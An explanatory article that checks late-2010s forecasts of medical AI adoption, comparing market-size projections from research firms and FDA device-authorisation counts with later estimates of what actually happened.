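# How Well Late-2010s Forecasts of AI Adoption in Medicine Held Up

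## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does part of the work of diagnosis, treatment or hospital administration that would otherwise need human judgement. Between 2015 and 2020 many people predicted how quickly it would spread. Market-research firms forecast sales, consultancies estimated savings, and technology companies described products that would soon advise on cancer treatment. Governments in the United States and Britain commissioned reviews, and scientists gave dates by which machines would outperform doctors. Many of those dates had passed by December 2026, but comparing the predictions with events is still difficult because forecasters often left out details needed to judge them.

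### The technology the forecasters had in mind

Most of the excitement concerned deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples, in this case medical images that doctors have already labelled. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published the first deep-learning detector of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. They tested it on two sets of retinal photographs, 9,963 in one and 1,748 in the other, and counted the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. According to *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning*, the program caught 90.3% and 87.0% of the cases that needed referral (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98.1% and 98.5% of the rest (its specificity). These results are very good, but they come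 from stored photographs, and no patient's treatment depended on the program's answers.

The best-known "cognitive computing" product was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, describe as "a cognitive computing system providing decision support". For a given cancer patient, it produced a ranked list of treatments under the headings "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to the systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, IBM built it from language-processing software, a limited amount of machine learning, and a body of knowledge that experts had curated, mostly from US cancer guidelines and from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Its medical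 knowledge therefore came largely from experts, whereas the retinal detector had learned from labelled cases.

Forecasters also counted software that predicts a patient's risk. It is unclear how much of this software is AI, since doctors had used risk scores based on ordinary statistics for decades. Health Education England's *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019), usually called the Topol Review after Eric Topol, the American physician who led it, lists old and new scores under one heading. One is the Electronic Frailty Index, which the National Health Service (NHS) began to deploy in 2017 and which uses family doctors' records to identify older people at risk of going into a care home. Others apply deep learning to hospital records to predict, for instance, that an inpatient is about to deteriorate. A forecaster who counts the statistical scores as AI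 starts from a much higher level of adoption than one who counts only machine learning.

### Why expectations rose

Some of the optimism had good grounds. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, wrote that computers were approaching clinical experts on complex vision tasks and that the excitement was "powered primarily by real innovation". The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* highlighted a similar result, that automated detection of skin cancer had performed comparably to dermatologists. It took this from a 2017 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

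Data mattered as much as method, because a learning program needs digital records to learn from, and American hospitals had moved their records onto computers. *Hype to Reality*, from the US government's health IT office (the Office of the National Coordinator, or ONC), named this rapid digitisation as the source of the opportunity. It also relayed JASON's three reasons why the time might be right: patients and professionals were frustrated with existing medical systems, networked smart devices were everywhere, and people had grown comfortable with services that companies like Amazon bring to the home. These reasons explain why somebody might want medical AI, but they have little bearing on whether a hospital could install it or would pay for it.

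The number of publications also grew, and it grew faster than the evidence. *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* charts the number of medical AI studies from 2010 to 2020. It calls the hype "unprecedented" but finds only a handful of practical uses with enough evidence behind them.

### Who made the forecasts, and for whom

Market-research firms sell reports to subscribers, and a press release with a striking number advertises the report. Frost & Sullivan (2016) told prospective customers that its studies rest on "extensive interviews with market participants". These participants know the market well, but those who sell the products also have reasons to expect it to grow.

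IT analysts such as Gartner advise organisations that buy technology, rate the suppliers, and define product categories. Pollock and Williams (2010) studied Gartner over several years and, in *The business of expectations*, call such firms "promissory organisations", meaning intermediaries that constantly produce claims about the future and help to shape the market they describe. They watched an English local council choose software for managing its dealings with the public. Gartner did not know the council's favoured supplier, which complained that Gartner had no category for what it offered. A Gartner analyst later met the supplier and was impressed, but the council soon dropped it. The case is not medical, but it is relevant to medical forecasts because whoever defines a category also decides what counts towards its size.

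According to Pollock and Williams, management consultancies started selling information about new IT in the 1980s. They mainly sell advice, and a free report on the future of health care shows potential clients what that advice might be worth. Their headline figure for medical AI was typically the amount a health system could save if the tools worked and everyone used them, not the amount anyone expected it to save.

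Companies with a product to sell or investors to attract have the most obvious motive for optimism. Pollock and Williams quote an argument by Geels and Smit that early promises have to be high to attract sponsors and get a technology onto the agenda, so they should not be put down to ignorance. Other scholars reply that a broken promise damages the reputation of whoever made it, which should keep promises honest. Pollock and Williams only partly agree. They suggest that a claim about next year may well damage its author's reputation, but a claim about the distant future involves too many uncertainties for anyone to really be held to it. If they are right, concern for reputation does least to restrain the long-range predictions that attracted most attention in medicine.

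Scientists mostly made their forecasts unpaid, in surveys, talks and interviews. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various activities, and their answer for surgery was 2053. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists in about five years. Such predictions are about what a machine can do. The forecasters were experts in AI but had no special knowledge of how hospitals buy equipment.

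Officials set the questions for government reviews. ONC and a sister agency asked JASON about technical capabilities, limitations and applications "that can be realized within the next ten years", which concerns what is feasible rather than what hospitals would actually do. The British health secretary asked Topol's board how technology was likely to change the work of clinical staff over two decades and what this implied for their training. The board made recommendations about training and gave a timeline from 2020 to 2040 for ten technologies, including automated image reading. It warned that the development of future technologies is "predictably unpredictable".

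### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it specifies a quantity, a population, a date and a way of measuring the result. In a Frost & Sullivan press release of January 2016, an analyst predicted that by 2025 AI systems "could be involved in everything", from managing the health of whole populations to running on-screen characters that answer patients' questions. This prediction can't be checked, because "could" is compatible with any outcome and a single trial in a single clinic would count as being "involved". The firm also estimated that yearly revenue in the market it studied would grow from $633.8 million in 2014 to $6,662.2 million in 2021. That estimate can be checked against a later figure, but only if the later figure counts the same products, which the release doesn't list.

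This last difficulty is common. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The forecast was clear, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from 15. They were working on a study that the foundation had commissioned, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). To be considered for assessment in that study, a forecast needed a clear time frame of ten years or more, enough elapsed time to judge it, an identifiable method, and specific language. Of 769 forecasts from 16 documents, 761 met these criteria. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of them, partly because they lacked time and partly because they lacked good information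 about what had happened.

Professional writers of forecasting questions try to specify in advance the source that will determine the answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that turns rough questions into usable ones. The instructions give as a bad example the question of whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Such a report may never exist. If several do, "or similar" could also let readers choose whichever one suits them.

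A forecast with a number and a date is still hard to check if its main verb or noun is vague. Pollock and Williams describe a Gartner analyst who reviewed his own predictions in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would become "a mainstream activity on 80% of the campuses" by 2001. Very few people raised their hands when he asked who thought this had happened. A few more did when he asked how many campuses had a large share of hybrid or blended courses, and he said that part of the prediction was coming true. Nobody could say what "mainstream" had meant, so he could reinterpret the prediction to fit the facts. The Topol Review's timeline has the same weakness. Its colours appear to measure a share of the workforce, from under 20% to 80% or more, but they represent the "perceived magnitude of impact" on care, from which the reader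 has to infer how many staff a technology affects.

Few forecasters say how sure they are. Open Philanthropy points out that getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for a forecaster who claimed 90%. For their most general result, Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Most commercial forecasts of medical AI gave only a single figure.

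Whoever checks a forecast must also decide how much error to allow. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Under that rule, a prediction made in 2016 for 2021 could be off by a year and a half either way. For quantities, Mullins also recorded partial successes, such as solar cells that reached 36% efficiency when the forecast was 40%. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used sales to judge the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, and found only four with more than $10 billion. Sales are easy to compare, but a medical tool could do a great deal of good in a small market. Funk also complains that hardly anyone assesses public forecasts of technology.

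### From authorisation to effect

Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the mistake of confusing a technology's existence with its widespread use, which matters a good deal in medicine. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, since engineers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Medical software goes through several stages between existing and being commonplace, and people count different things at each.

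| Step | What one can count | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Products that a regulator permits a company to sell | Hospitals do not want the product, or cannot afford it |
| Bought | Contracts, licences, revenue | Nobody connects it to the hospital's other systems |
| Available | Hospitals or departments where staff could open it | Staff ignore it |
| Used once | Doctors who have tried it | They do not come back to it |
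| Used routinely | Share of eligible patients or scans it touches | It changes no decision, or saves no time |
| Effects | Spending, jobs, patients' health | One of these may move while the others stay put |

Adoption, the share of a group that uses a tool at all, belongs in the middle of the table. Intensity of use, how often adopters use it, comes further down. In a hypothetical example, half of hospitals buy an image-reading program, half of those get it working, and radiologists there run it on a fifth of suitable scans. If the hospitals are of similar size, the program is used on 5% of suitable scans, although the vendor could truthfully announce that half of hospitals are customers.

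Different people decide at each step, and they ask different questions. A regulator wants to know whether a device is safe and does what its maker claims. A finance director wants to know who will pay. A radiologist with a full worklist mostly cares whether it slows things down. *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* describes adoption as a continuing negotiation over where, when and under what conditions staff can safely use a system, and very rarely as a single yes-or-no decision. Most published research comes from before the table begins or from isolated places within it. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that the vast majority of examples in the medical literature come from select organisations or groups of patients.

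The Topol Review gives an example from outside AI of the gap between availability and use. Almost 90% of the British population regularly used the internet, yet fewer than a quarter had registered for online services with their family doctor. The steps also do not always happen in order, since a doctor with a phone can use a free app that no hospital bought. Nor do the final effects always occur together. A program that speeds up the reading of scans might lead a hospital to order more scans, in which case spending would rise and no radiologist would lose a job.

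### Growth rates and S-shaped curves

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. The share of people who have adopted tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Frank Bass, who studied sales of new consumer goods in the 1960s, described this with an equation. If F is the share that has adopted, the rate of new adoption is (p + qF)(1 − F), where p reflects adoption on people's own initiative and q reflects copying others. Growth is slow while F is small because there are few people to copy. It speeds up as F rises, then slows as fewer people are left to adopt and (1 − F) approaches zero.

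Market forecasts usually come with a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) instead, the constant yearly rate that would carry the starting value to the end value:

CAGR = (end value / start value)^(1/years) − 1

Frost & Sullivan's figures give an annual growth rate of (6,662.2 / 633.8)^(1/7) − 1, or about 40%, which matches the rate the firm announced. Small changes in the rate make large differences over seven years, with 30% a year multiplying a market by about 6, 40% by about 10.5 and 50% by about 17. The rate depends only on the first and last values, so it would be the same whether the growth came evenly or all in the last year.

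Early on, an S-shaped curve is hard to tell from constant percentage growth, which is why extrapolation goes wrong there. If 5% of hospitals use a tool and the number grows by 40% a year, 74% will use it after eight years and 103%, which is impossible, after nine. Sales have no such obvious limit, because customers can pay more or buy more products, so a revenue forecast can keep growing at a rate that would make an adoption forecast clearly impossible.

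## Forecasts of market size

Market size, the total yearly sales in a category, is one of the hardest forecast quantities to check, even though a forecast usually includes two dates, two dollar figures and a growth rate. The companies that forecasters named as leaders in medical AI include Intel, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson, which make most of their money from other things. An outsider therefore can't add up the market from company accounts and usually has to rely on a later estimate from another market-research firm.

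### The main forecasts

Frost & Sullivan's January 2016 forecast ended at about $6.66 billion in 2021. Its *AI and cognitive computing are expected to generate over $150 billion* (September 2018) forecast that the market for AI in healthcare IT would grow by 68.55% a year from 2018 to reach $6.16 billion in 2022.

Forecasts for 2025 were several times larger. BIS Research (2017) expected $28 billion, with growth of 45.1% a year from 2017. Its forecast covered diagnostic software and administrative tools as well as drug discovery, clinical trials and robot-assisted surgery. Its analyst thought personal health assistants were the most used application, and the firm gave the example of Babylon, a phone app that checks a user's symptoms against a database of diseases. Statista's *Global market size for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2017), which reprints the BIS figures, gives a market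 size of roughly $1 billion for 2016.

Tractica, a market-intelligence firm, raised its forecast sharply between 2017 and 2018. TMCnet's *Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Software, Hardware, and Services Market to Reach $19.3 Billion* (2017) reports that the firm expected software sales across 21 uses to rise from $165 million in 2017 to $5.6 billion in 2025, with hardware and services sold alongside the software bringing the total to $19.3 billion. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Projected to Surpass $34 Billion by 2025* (2018) reports a forecast for 22 uses, with software sales rising from $511.7 million in 2018 to $8.6 billion in 2025 and the total reaching over $34 billion. MedTech Dive puts the 2018 total at $2.1 billion.

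Meticulous Research forecast that the market would reach $27.6 billion by 2025, growing by 43.5% a year from 2018. This total also includes hardware, services and drug discovery, and the buyers include drug companies and patients, according to MarketPublishers' catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Market*. Hospital workflow was the largest segment in 2018, which Meticulous attributed mainly to chatbots and smart speakers.

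| Forecaster | What the total includes | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan, January 2016 | AI and "cognitive computing" in healthcare, products not listed | $633.8m (2014) | $6.66bn (2021) | 40% |
| Tractica, September 2017 | Software, hardware and services for 21 uses | Software only: $165m (2017) | $19.3bn (2025) | Software only: 55%* |
| BIS Research, October 2017 | Includes surgical robots and drug discovery | $1.4bn* (2017) | $28bn (2025) | 45.1% |
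| Frost & Sullivan, September 2018 | Healthcare IT, without sales to drug companies | $0.76bn* (2018) | $6.16bn (2022) | 68.55% |
| Tractica, September 2018 | Software, hardware and services for 22 uses | $2.1bn (2018) | Over $34bn (2025) | 49%* |
| Meticulous Research | Software, hardware and services, including drug discovery | $2.2bn* (2018) | $27.6bn (2025) | 43.5% |

The starred figures follow from the others by the growth formula.

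Other forecasts for 2025 were similar in size. PYMNTS's *AI Healthcare Mkt Projected To Reach $36B By 2025* reports a forecast of $36.1 billion, with growth of 50.2% a year. Imaging Technology News' *Artificial intelligence in the healthcare market predicted to witness steady growth* (2020) has the market growing from $2.5 billion in 2018 to $31.3 billion in 2025, at 41.5% a year. But seven years of growth at 41.5% would take $2.5 billion only to $28.4 billion, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the rate covers different years.

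Tractica's two forecasts are the more revealing pair, because the same firm made them with nearly the same list of uses. Its total for 2025 rose by about three quarters in twelve months. At a constant growth rate, the 2017 forecast implies about $256 million of software sales in 2018, but in September 2018 the firm put that year's sales at $511.7 million, twice as much. One extra use on the list is unlikely to explain the difference. Firms ought to revise their figures as they learn more, but if an estimate of the current year can double, an estimate for seven years ahead needs very wide error bars, and Tractica's announcements gave none.

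Software made up less than a third of the 2025 total in both forecasts, and about a quarter in the second. Tractica expected most of the $34 billion to come from hardware and services. Comparing that figure with later sales of software alone would therefore show a large shortfall even if Tractica's forecast were exactly right.

### The two Frost & Sullivan forecasts

Frost & Sullivan's forecasts of 2016 and 2018 end at nearly the same value, $6.66 billion and $6.16 billion, one year apart. They start in very different places. If the market had grown evenly on the path the firm set out in 2016, sales in 2018 would have been

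$633.8 million × 1.40⁴ ≈ $2.4 billion.

The 2018 forecast gives an end value and a growth rate over four years, so its starting value must be

$6.16 billion / 1.6855⁴ ≈ $0.76 billion.

That is less than a third of the first figure. If both forecasts describe the same market, sales had fallen far behind the firm's expectations by 2018. The firm still expected the market to reach almost the same size, but a year later than it had first forecast, and it raised the growth rate from 40% to nearly 69%. The new forecast implies sales of about $3.7 billion in 2021, a little over half of what the firm had forecast for that year in 2016. The 2018 announcement also called uptake "slow" and said that only 15–20% of end users were actively using AI to change how they delivered care.

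The 2016 forecast is hard to reconcile with sales of $0.76 billion in 2018, even if it didn't assume even growth. To reach that figure and then the forecast $6.66 billion in 2021, sales would have had to grow by about 5% a year for four years and then more than double every year for three. A firm announcing growth of 40% a year is unlikely to have had this in mind.

A better defence of the earlier forecast is that the two studies may have covered different products. Frost & Sullivan's *Artificial Intelligence Market* (2018), the catalogue entry for the second study, lists the products the firm counted in three groups (clinical, operational and financial), ranging from patient records and imaging IT to wearables, supply-chain software and cybersecurity. The study discussed drug companies but left them out of its revenue figures. The 2016 announcement has no such list, and if the earlier total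 included sales to drug companies, some of the gap between $2.4 billion and $0.76 billion reflects a narrower definition.

It is also unclear how the firm counted products that are only partly AI. The 2018 study forecast revenue for IT segments that "leverage AI to augment product functionalities". If a hospital paid $10 million for a patient-records system with one AI feature, the firm might have counted all of that money or only a share, and the catalogue entry doesn't specify which. The comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that Frost & Sullivan lowered its estimate of the market at the time while keeping its outlook for the future.

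### How one figure travelled

Frost & Sullivan's 2016 forecast reached many people who had never heard of the firm. In June 2017 the consultancy Accenture published a report on AI in health care, mainly about savings, with a headline figure of $150 billion a year. In *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care*, Leaf (2017) wrote in *Fortune* that Accenture "projects" a market growing by 40% a year, from around $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021. The years, growth rate and dollar figures match Frost & Sullivan's after rounding, but the article doesn't mention that firm.

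Leaf also wrote that Accenture's report echoed earlier assessments of the market, and cited the data firm CB Insights' count of 188 investment deals in healthcare AI between 2012 and 2016. Those deals are evidence of investors' enthusiasm but have no direct bearing on what hospitals would buy. A reader who had seen the Frost & Sullivan announcement in 2016 and the *Fortune* article in 2017 could easily have concluded that two firms had studied the question separately and reached almost the same figure.

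Other figures were also hard to trace to their sources. In a preview of 2019, MedTech Dive cited the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for the claim that most imaging startups focused on image analysis, and said in the same sentence that the imaging market was on track for $2 billion by 2023. Another MedTech Dive article credits the $2 billion to Signify Research, a British firm. Reports of Tractica's forecast gave different starting points for the market's growth to $34 billion. Healthcare Innovation gave $1 billion in 2017, while MedTech Dive gave $2.1 billion in 2018. Both could be true, but the market would then have doubled in the first year and would need to grow more slowly afterwards than the comparison with 2017 suggests.

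### Imaging, where one firm kept measuring

Signify Research made the forecast that is easiest to check. In 2018 it expected the world market for machine learning in medical imaging to top $2 billion by 2023. It defined that market as software for automated detection, quantification, decision support and diagnosis and, according to MedTech Dive, valued it at less than $500 million at the time. It then covered the same market again almost every year.

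Signify analyst Parekh made the first revision in 2020, forecasting almost $1.5 billion by 2024 in *Medical imaging AI market projected for strong growth*. Parekh acknowledged that growth had been slower than many in the industry had anticipated, even before the pandemic slowed it further. Signify Research (2021) lowered the forecast to almost $1.2 billion by 2025. The firm's later forecasts were higher, but for later years: almost $1.4 billion by 2026 (Signify Research, 2022), more than $1.73 billion by 2027 (Signify Research, 2023), and over $2 billion by 2028 (Thompson and Baker, 2024).

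| Published | Forecast | Signify's estimate of actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over $2bn by 2023 | Under $500m at the time |
| 2020 | Almost $1.5bn by 2024 | |
| 2021 | Almost $1.2bn by 2025 | |
| 2022 | Almost $1.4bn by 2026 | Over $400m in 2021 |
| 2023 | Over $1.73bn by 2027 | $576m in 2022 |
| 2024 | Over $2bn by 2028 | Over $700m in 2023 |

Sales in 2023 were therefore a little over a third of what the firm had forecast five years earlier, and the forecast date for reaching $2 billion had moved from 2023 to 2028. The firm's 2018 announcement had listed several obstacles, which were a difficult regulatory process, too few large studies, poor integration with radiologists' systems and hospitals' reluctance to buy from many small suppliers. It expected the research budgets of the big imaging and technology companies to "knock down the remaining barriers", and its error was mostly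 about how long that would take.

The later forecasts did better. If sales follow the path Thompson and Baker projected, growing 21% a year to just over $2 billion in 2028, they come to about $0.9 billion in 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025. By those figures, the 2020 forecast is about 60% too high, but the 2021 forecast, which had the advantage of being extrapolated from a few years of real sales, is nearly right. This verdict is provisional because the figures for 2024 and 2025 are themselves projections.

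Signify's estimates have weaknesses too. The firm relies on interviews and on sales data that the leading vendors report to it, and it sells its research to vendors. Publishing a lower forecast and admitting to slow growth can't have pleased all of them, which is some reason to trust the numbers. Its estimates of past years also changed. In 2022 it put 2021 sales at just over $400 million, but the increase it reported a year later implies a figure nearer $500 million. About a third of the market it measured in 2021 was AI tools bundled with larger image-viewing systems, and deciding how much of a bundle's price to attribute to the AI is a matter of judgement.

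Other firms' estimates differ from Signify's by much more than this. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Imaging Market* (2025) estimates the 2023 imaging AI market at $1.29 billion, including hardware and services as well as software. Research and Markets' *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* estimates $2.6 billion for the same year, and Marketstrat's *World Market for AI in Medical Imaging* estimates $2.7 billion. If either of the last two estimates is right, Signify's 2018 forecast was too low.

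Differences in definition can't explain all of the variation between estimates. Marketstrat counts software that detects, triages, quantifies or automates findings in scans, which is very close to what Signify counts, but its total is almost four times as large. Marketstrat may include more suppliers or attribute more of each contract to AI. A single firm can also give very different estimates under different labels. MarketsandMarkets expects its "medical imaging" market to grow by 22.4% a year from $1.65 billion in 2024, which makes about $2 billion in 2025, while its *Radiology AI Market* puts "radiology AI" at $0.76 billion that year.

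Signify's own series is still the best test of its forecast, because the same firm made the forecast and measured the outcome, using roughly the same definition. Replacing its $700 million with another source's $2.7 billion just because the larger figure makes the forecast look accurate would be a mistake.

### What the wider market turned out to be

Frost & Sullivan's first forecast put the market at $6.66 billion in 2021, its final year. That is only 9% above a later estimate of $6.1 billion for the world market, which Intel's *AI in Healthcare* quotes from Research and Markets, a seller of market reports. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the two firms may have counted different things. Frost & Sullivan's own 2018 forecast also pointed to only about $3.7 billion for 2021, though its scope may have been narrower.

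The $6.1 billion also seems inconsistent with Signify's figure for imaging. Tractica had expected image analysis to be one of the three largest uses of medical AI. If Signify is right that sales of imaging software were between $400 million and $500 million in 2021, imaging made up less than a tenth of the $6.1 billion. Hardware, consulting and drug discovery could account for the rest. But in that case, the match with the 2016 forecast is weak evidence that hospitals were buying diagnostic AI at the predicted pace, which is what most readers of the forecast would have wanted to know.

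There is no good figure to compare with the second Frost & Sullivan forecast, of $6.16 billion in 2022. Growth from $6.1 billion in 2021 to the $64.11 billion that Research and Markets expected for 2027 would be about 48% a year, which implies roughly $9 billion in 2022. That would make Frost & Sullivan's forecast too low, but there is no evidence that the $9 billion covers only healthcare IT, and if it doesn't, the two figures can't be compared.

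Estimates of the whole market in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. Grand View Research's *AI in Healthcare Market to Reach USD 505.6 Billion by 2033* (2026) gives $36.7 billion. MarketPublishers' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare Market* lists a study that gives $21.66 billion. Research and Markets' *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Strategic Intelligence Report 2025* (2025) gives $11.9 billion for 2024 across healthcare providers, drug companies and medical devices, including hardware such as robotics and imaging systems. At the report's growth rate of about 37% a year, the 2025 figure would be roughly $16.3 billion. The table divides each old forecast by each of these estimates, so 1.0 means the forecast matches the estimate and 2.0 means it is twice as high.

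| Forecast for 2025 | Against Grand View Research, $36.7bn | Against MarketPublishers, $21.66bn | Against Research and Markets, about $16.3bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica, 2017: $19.3bn | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Meticulous Research: $27.6bn | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| BIS Research: $28bn | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Tractica, 2018: $34bn | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Every forecast in the table is too low by one estimate of the actual market size and too high by another. Tractica's forecast of $34 billion is the most accurate of the four or the least accurate, depending on which estimate is used.

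The later estimates do not establish that the forecasters were roughly right, because they come from the same industry that produced the forecasts. They are also in the tens of billions of dollars, and Frost & Sullivan's growth rate of 40% a year, continued from 2014 to 2025, would give about $25.7 billion, well within their range. But if the firms use similar methods and similarly broad categories, their figures may agree for that reason, regardless of how much has been spent. The later estimates also serve as starting points for new forecasts, such as Grand View's, which reaches $505.6 billion in 2033 at 38.9% growth a year.

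Yap, Xiao and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025*, a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, that American healthcare organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Menlo combined a commissioned survey of more than 700 executives with an analysis of vendors' revenue. The firm invests in several companies that sell these products and in Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, so it has a reason to present the market as large and growing fast. Its figure is nevertheless about a twentieth of what BIS and Meticulous had forecast for the world.

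Most of the difference probably comes from how the market was defined. Menlo counted only healthcare-specific products that use generative AI, which in practice means large language models (LLMs), text-writing systems trained on large amounts of text. Its $1.4 billion therefore excludes the image-reading software that Signify measures, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT, even if a hospital pays for them. Menlo also surveyed only the United States. Adding roughly $1 billion for imaging software worldwide would still leave a total far below $20 billion, but the two figures cover different places, and neither includes robots, scanners or older risk-prediction software.

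Of Menlo's total, $600 million went to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and $450 million to software for coding and billing. Frost & Sullivan's 2018 study had listed automated documentation and the pre-authorisation of insurance claims among its five growth opportunities, which was a fair guide to where hospitals might want help. This money did not go to the imaging tools and personal health assistants in the other forecasts.

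Buyers can also spend more on AI than vendors earn from sales. According to Yap and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is investing more than $1 billion in over 200 AI projects over the next few years, and some of that will presumably pay its own staff. They also found that 66% of drug companies were looking to build or adapt their own models. An analyst who adds up sales of medical AI products may count none of what a company spends on staff and computing to build its own model.

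### Which forecasts can be judged

The best test would be for each forecaster to measure the same market category in the target year and publish the result. Signify did this for imaging, and its 2018 forecast proved wrong. Most firms that forecast the whole market later published something other than a result for the category they had forecast.

The BIS forecast comes closest to being an exception. BIS Research's *U.S. AI in healthcare market Projected to Reach $229.70 Billion by 2034* (2025) covers only the United States and projects growth of 40.41% a year. Working backwards at that rate gives about $10.8 billion for 2025. The firm's old forecast of $28 billion worldwide would then be right if the United States made up 39% of the market, which is plausible, since BIS ranked North America as the largest region in 2016. But this only compares one projection with another. The $10.8 billion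 is also hard to reconcile with Menlo's estimate that American healthcare spends $63 billion a year on all administrative IT, unless much of the $10.8 billion went on areas such as surgical robots and drug discovery.

Meticulous and Frost & Sullivan later published studies that cover only medical imaging. Meticulous Research's *AI in Medical Imaging Market* (2026) values imaging AI at $2.37 billion in 2026, which can't confirm or refute a forecast of $27.6 billion for the whole market. Frost & Sullivan's *AI-enabled Medical Imaging Market, Global, 2024–2028* uses 2023 as its base year, so it has no figure to compare with either of the firm's earlier totals. These four earlier forecasts, including both of Frost & Sullivan's, give an amount and a date but no repeatable way to measure the result.

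Tractica's 2018 forecast is a little easier to check because the firm broke it down by use. It expected medical image analysis, virtual assistants for patients and staff, and computational drug discovery each to bring in more than $1.1 billion in software sales in 2025. Signify's path gives about $1.1 billion for imaging software that year, which would make the image analysis forecast nearly exact, but MarketsandMarkets' $0.76 billion for radiology AI would make it too high by almost half. There is no comparable figure for drug discovery. Menlo found most life-sciences companies still experimenting in 2025 and spending less than $50 million on the healthcare-specific tools it counted, but it excluded the non-LLM software that Tractica probably had in mind. So only the image analysis forecast, about a thirtieth of the $34 billion total, can be compared with sales of roughly the same thing,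 and it may well have been right.

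## Devices authorised for sale and devices used

Authorisations to sell medical devices are far easier to count than sales, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. The number of devices on the list has grown at about the rate that one market-research firm predicted for revenue. Evidence of use is patchier and comes mostly from the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. These bills suggest a small amount of use, limited to very few tools, but they also leave out a good deal.

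### How the FDA authorises a device

Companies have three routes to market. By far the most common is 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the company can request De Novo classification. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category of device with its own product code. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

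Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, identified the regulatory pathway for all 1,614 entries on the list up to June 2026. The FDA had cleared 1,553 of them (96%) through 510(k), granted 40 De Novo requests and given 21 premarket approvals. Journalists and researchers often describe the whole list as "FDA-approved", but strictly speaking, only the 21 devices with premarket approval are.

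Once a De Novo device is on sale, other companies can use it as their predicate. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that alerts a stroke team when a scan suggests that a large artery in the brain is blocked. This created a category for software that triages scans and sends alerts, and by June 2026 the FDA had cleared 85 more submissions in it, from 27 groups of manufacturers. Alshahrani also cites earlier research that traced many AI devices' chains of predicates back to devices without AI.

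In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares a new device with an older one, and the company usually doesn't have to prove that patients do better with the new device. This is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind, and Alshahrani doesn't regard it as a sign of weak oversight in itself. But it means the number of authorisations can grow without a matching increase in evidence that the devices help patients.

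### The growth of the list

The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025, which is compound growth of 38.4% a year from 2016 to 2025. It authorised 181 in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 176 in the same months of 2025, although it will add some of the 2026 decisions to its list late.

Signify's figures for imaging software suggest that authorisations are a poor measure of the market, because they grew much faster than sales. Authorisations grew at almost exactly the 40% a year that Frost & Sullivan had forecast in 2016 for sales. Signify named a difficult regulatory process as one of the obstacles to sales in its 2018 forecast. The list of authorised devices passed 100 entries that year and 500 in 2022, and most of the new ones were in radiology. Yet sales of imaging software in 2023 were only a little over a third of what Signify had forecast.

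Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 331 authorisations in 2025 and 1,430 in total by the end of that year, using an earlier copy of the list. Alshahrani's figures are slightly higher, at 335 and 1,433, probably because the FDA added entries between the two copies. Both counts rely on the FDA's list, so their agreement does not show that the list is complete. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching its own documents for AI-related terms, and when it launched the list it warned that this was "not a comprehensive list".

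Some products also have more than one entry, because a company that extends its software and submits it again gets a new entry. Aidoc, which makes software that flags urgent findings on scans, has 35 entries for six products. Alshahrani counted 1,195 distinct devices after merging entries with the same manufacturer and product name.

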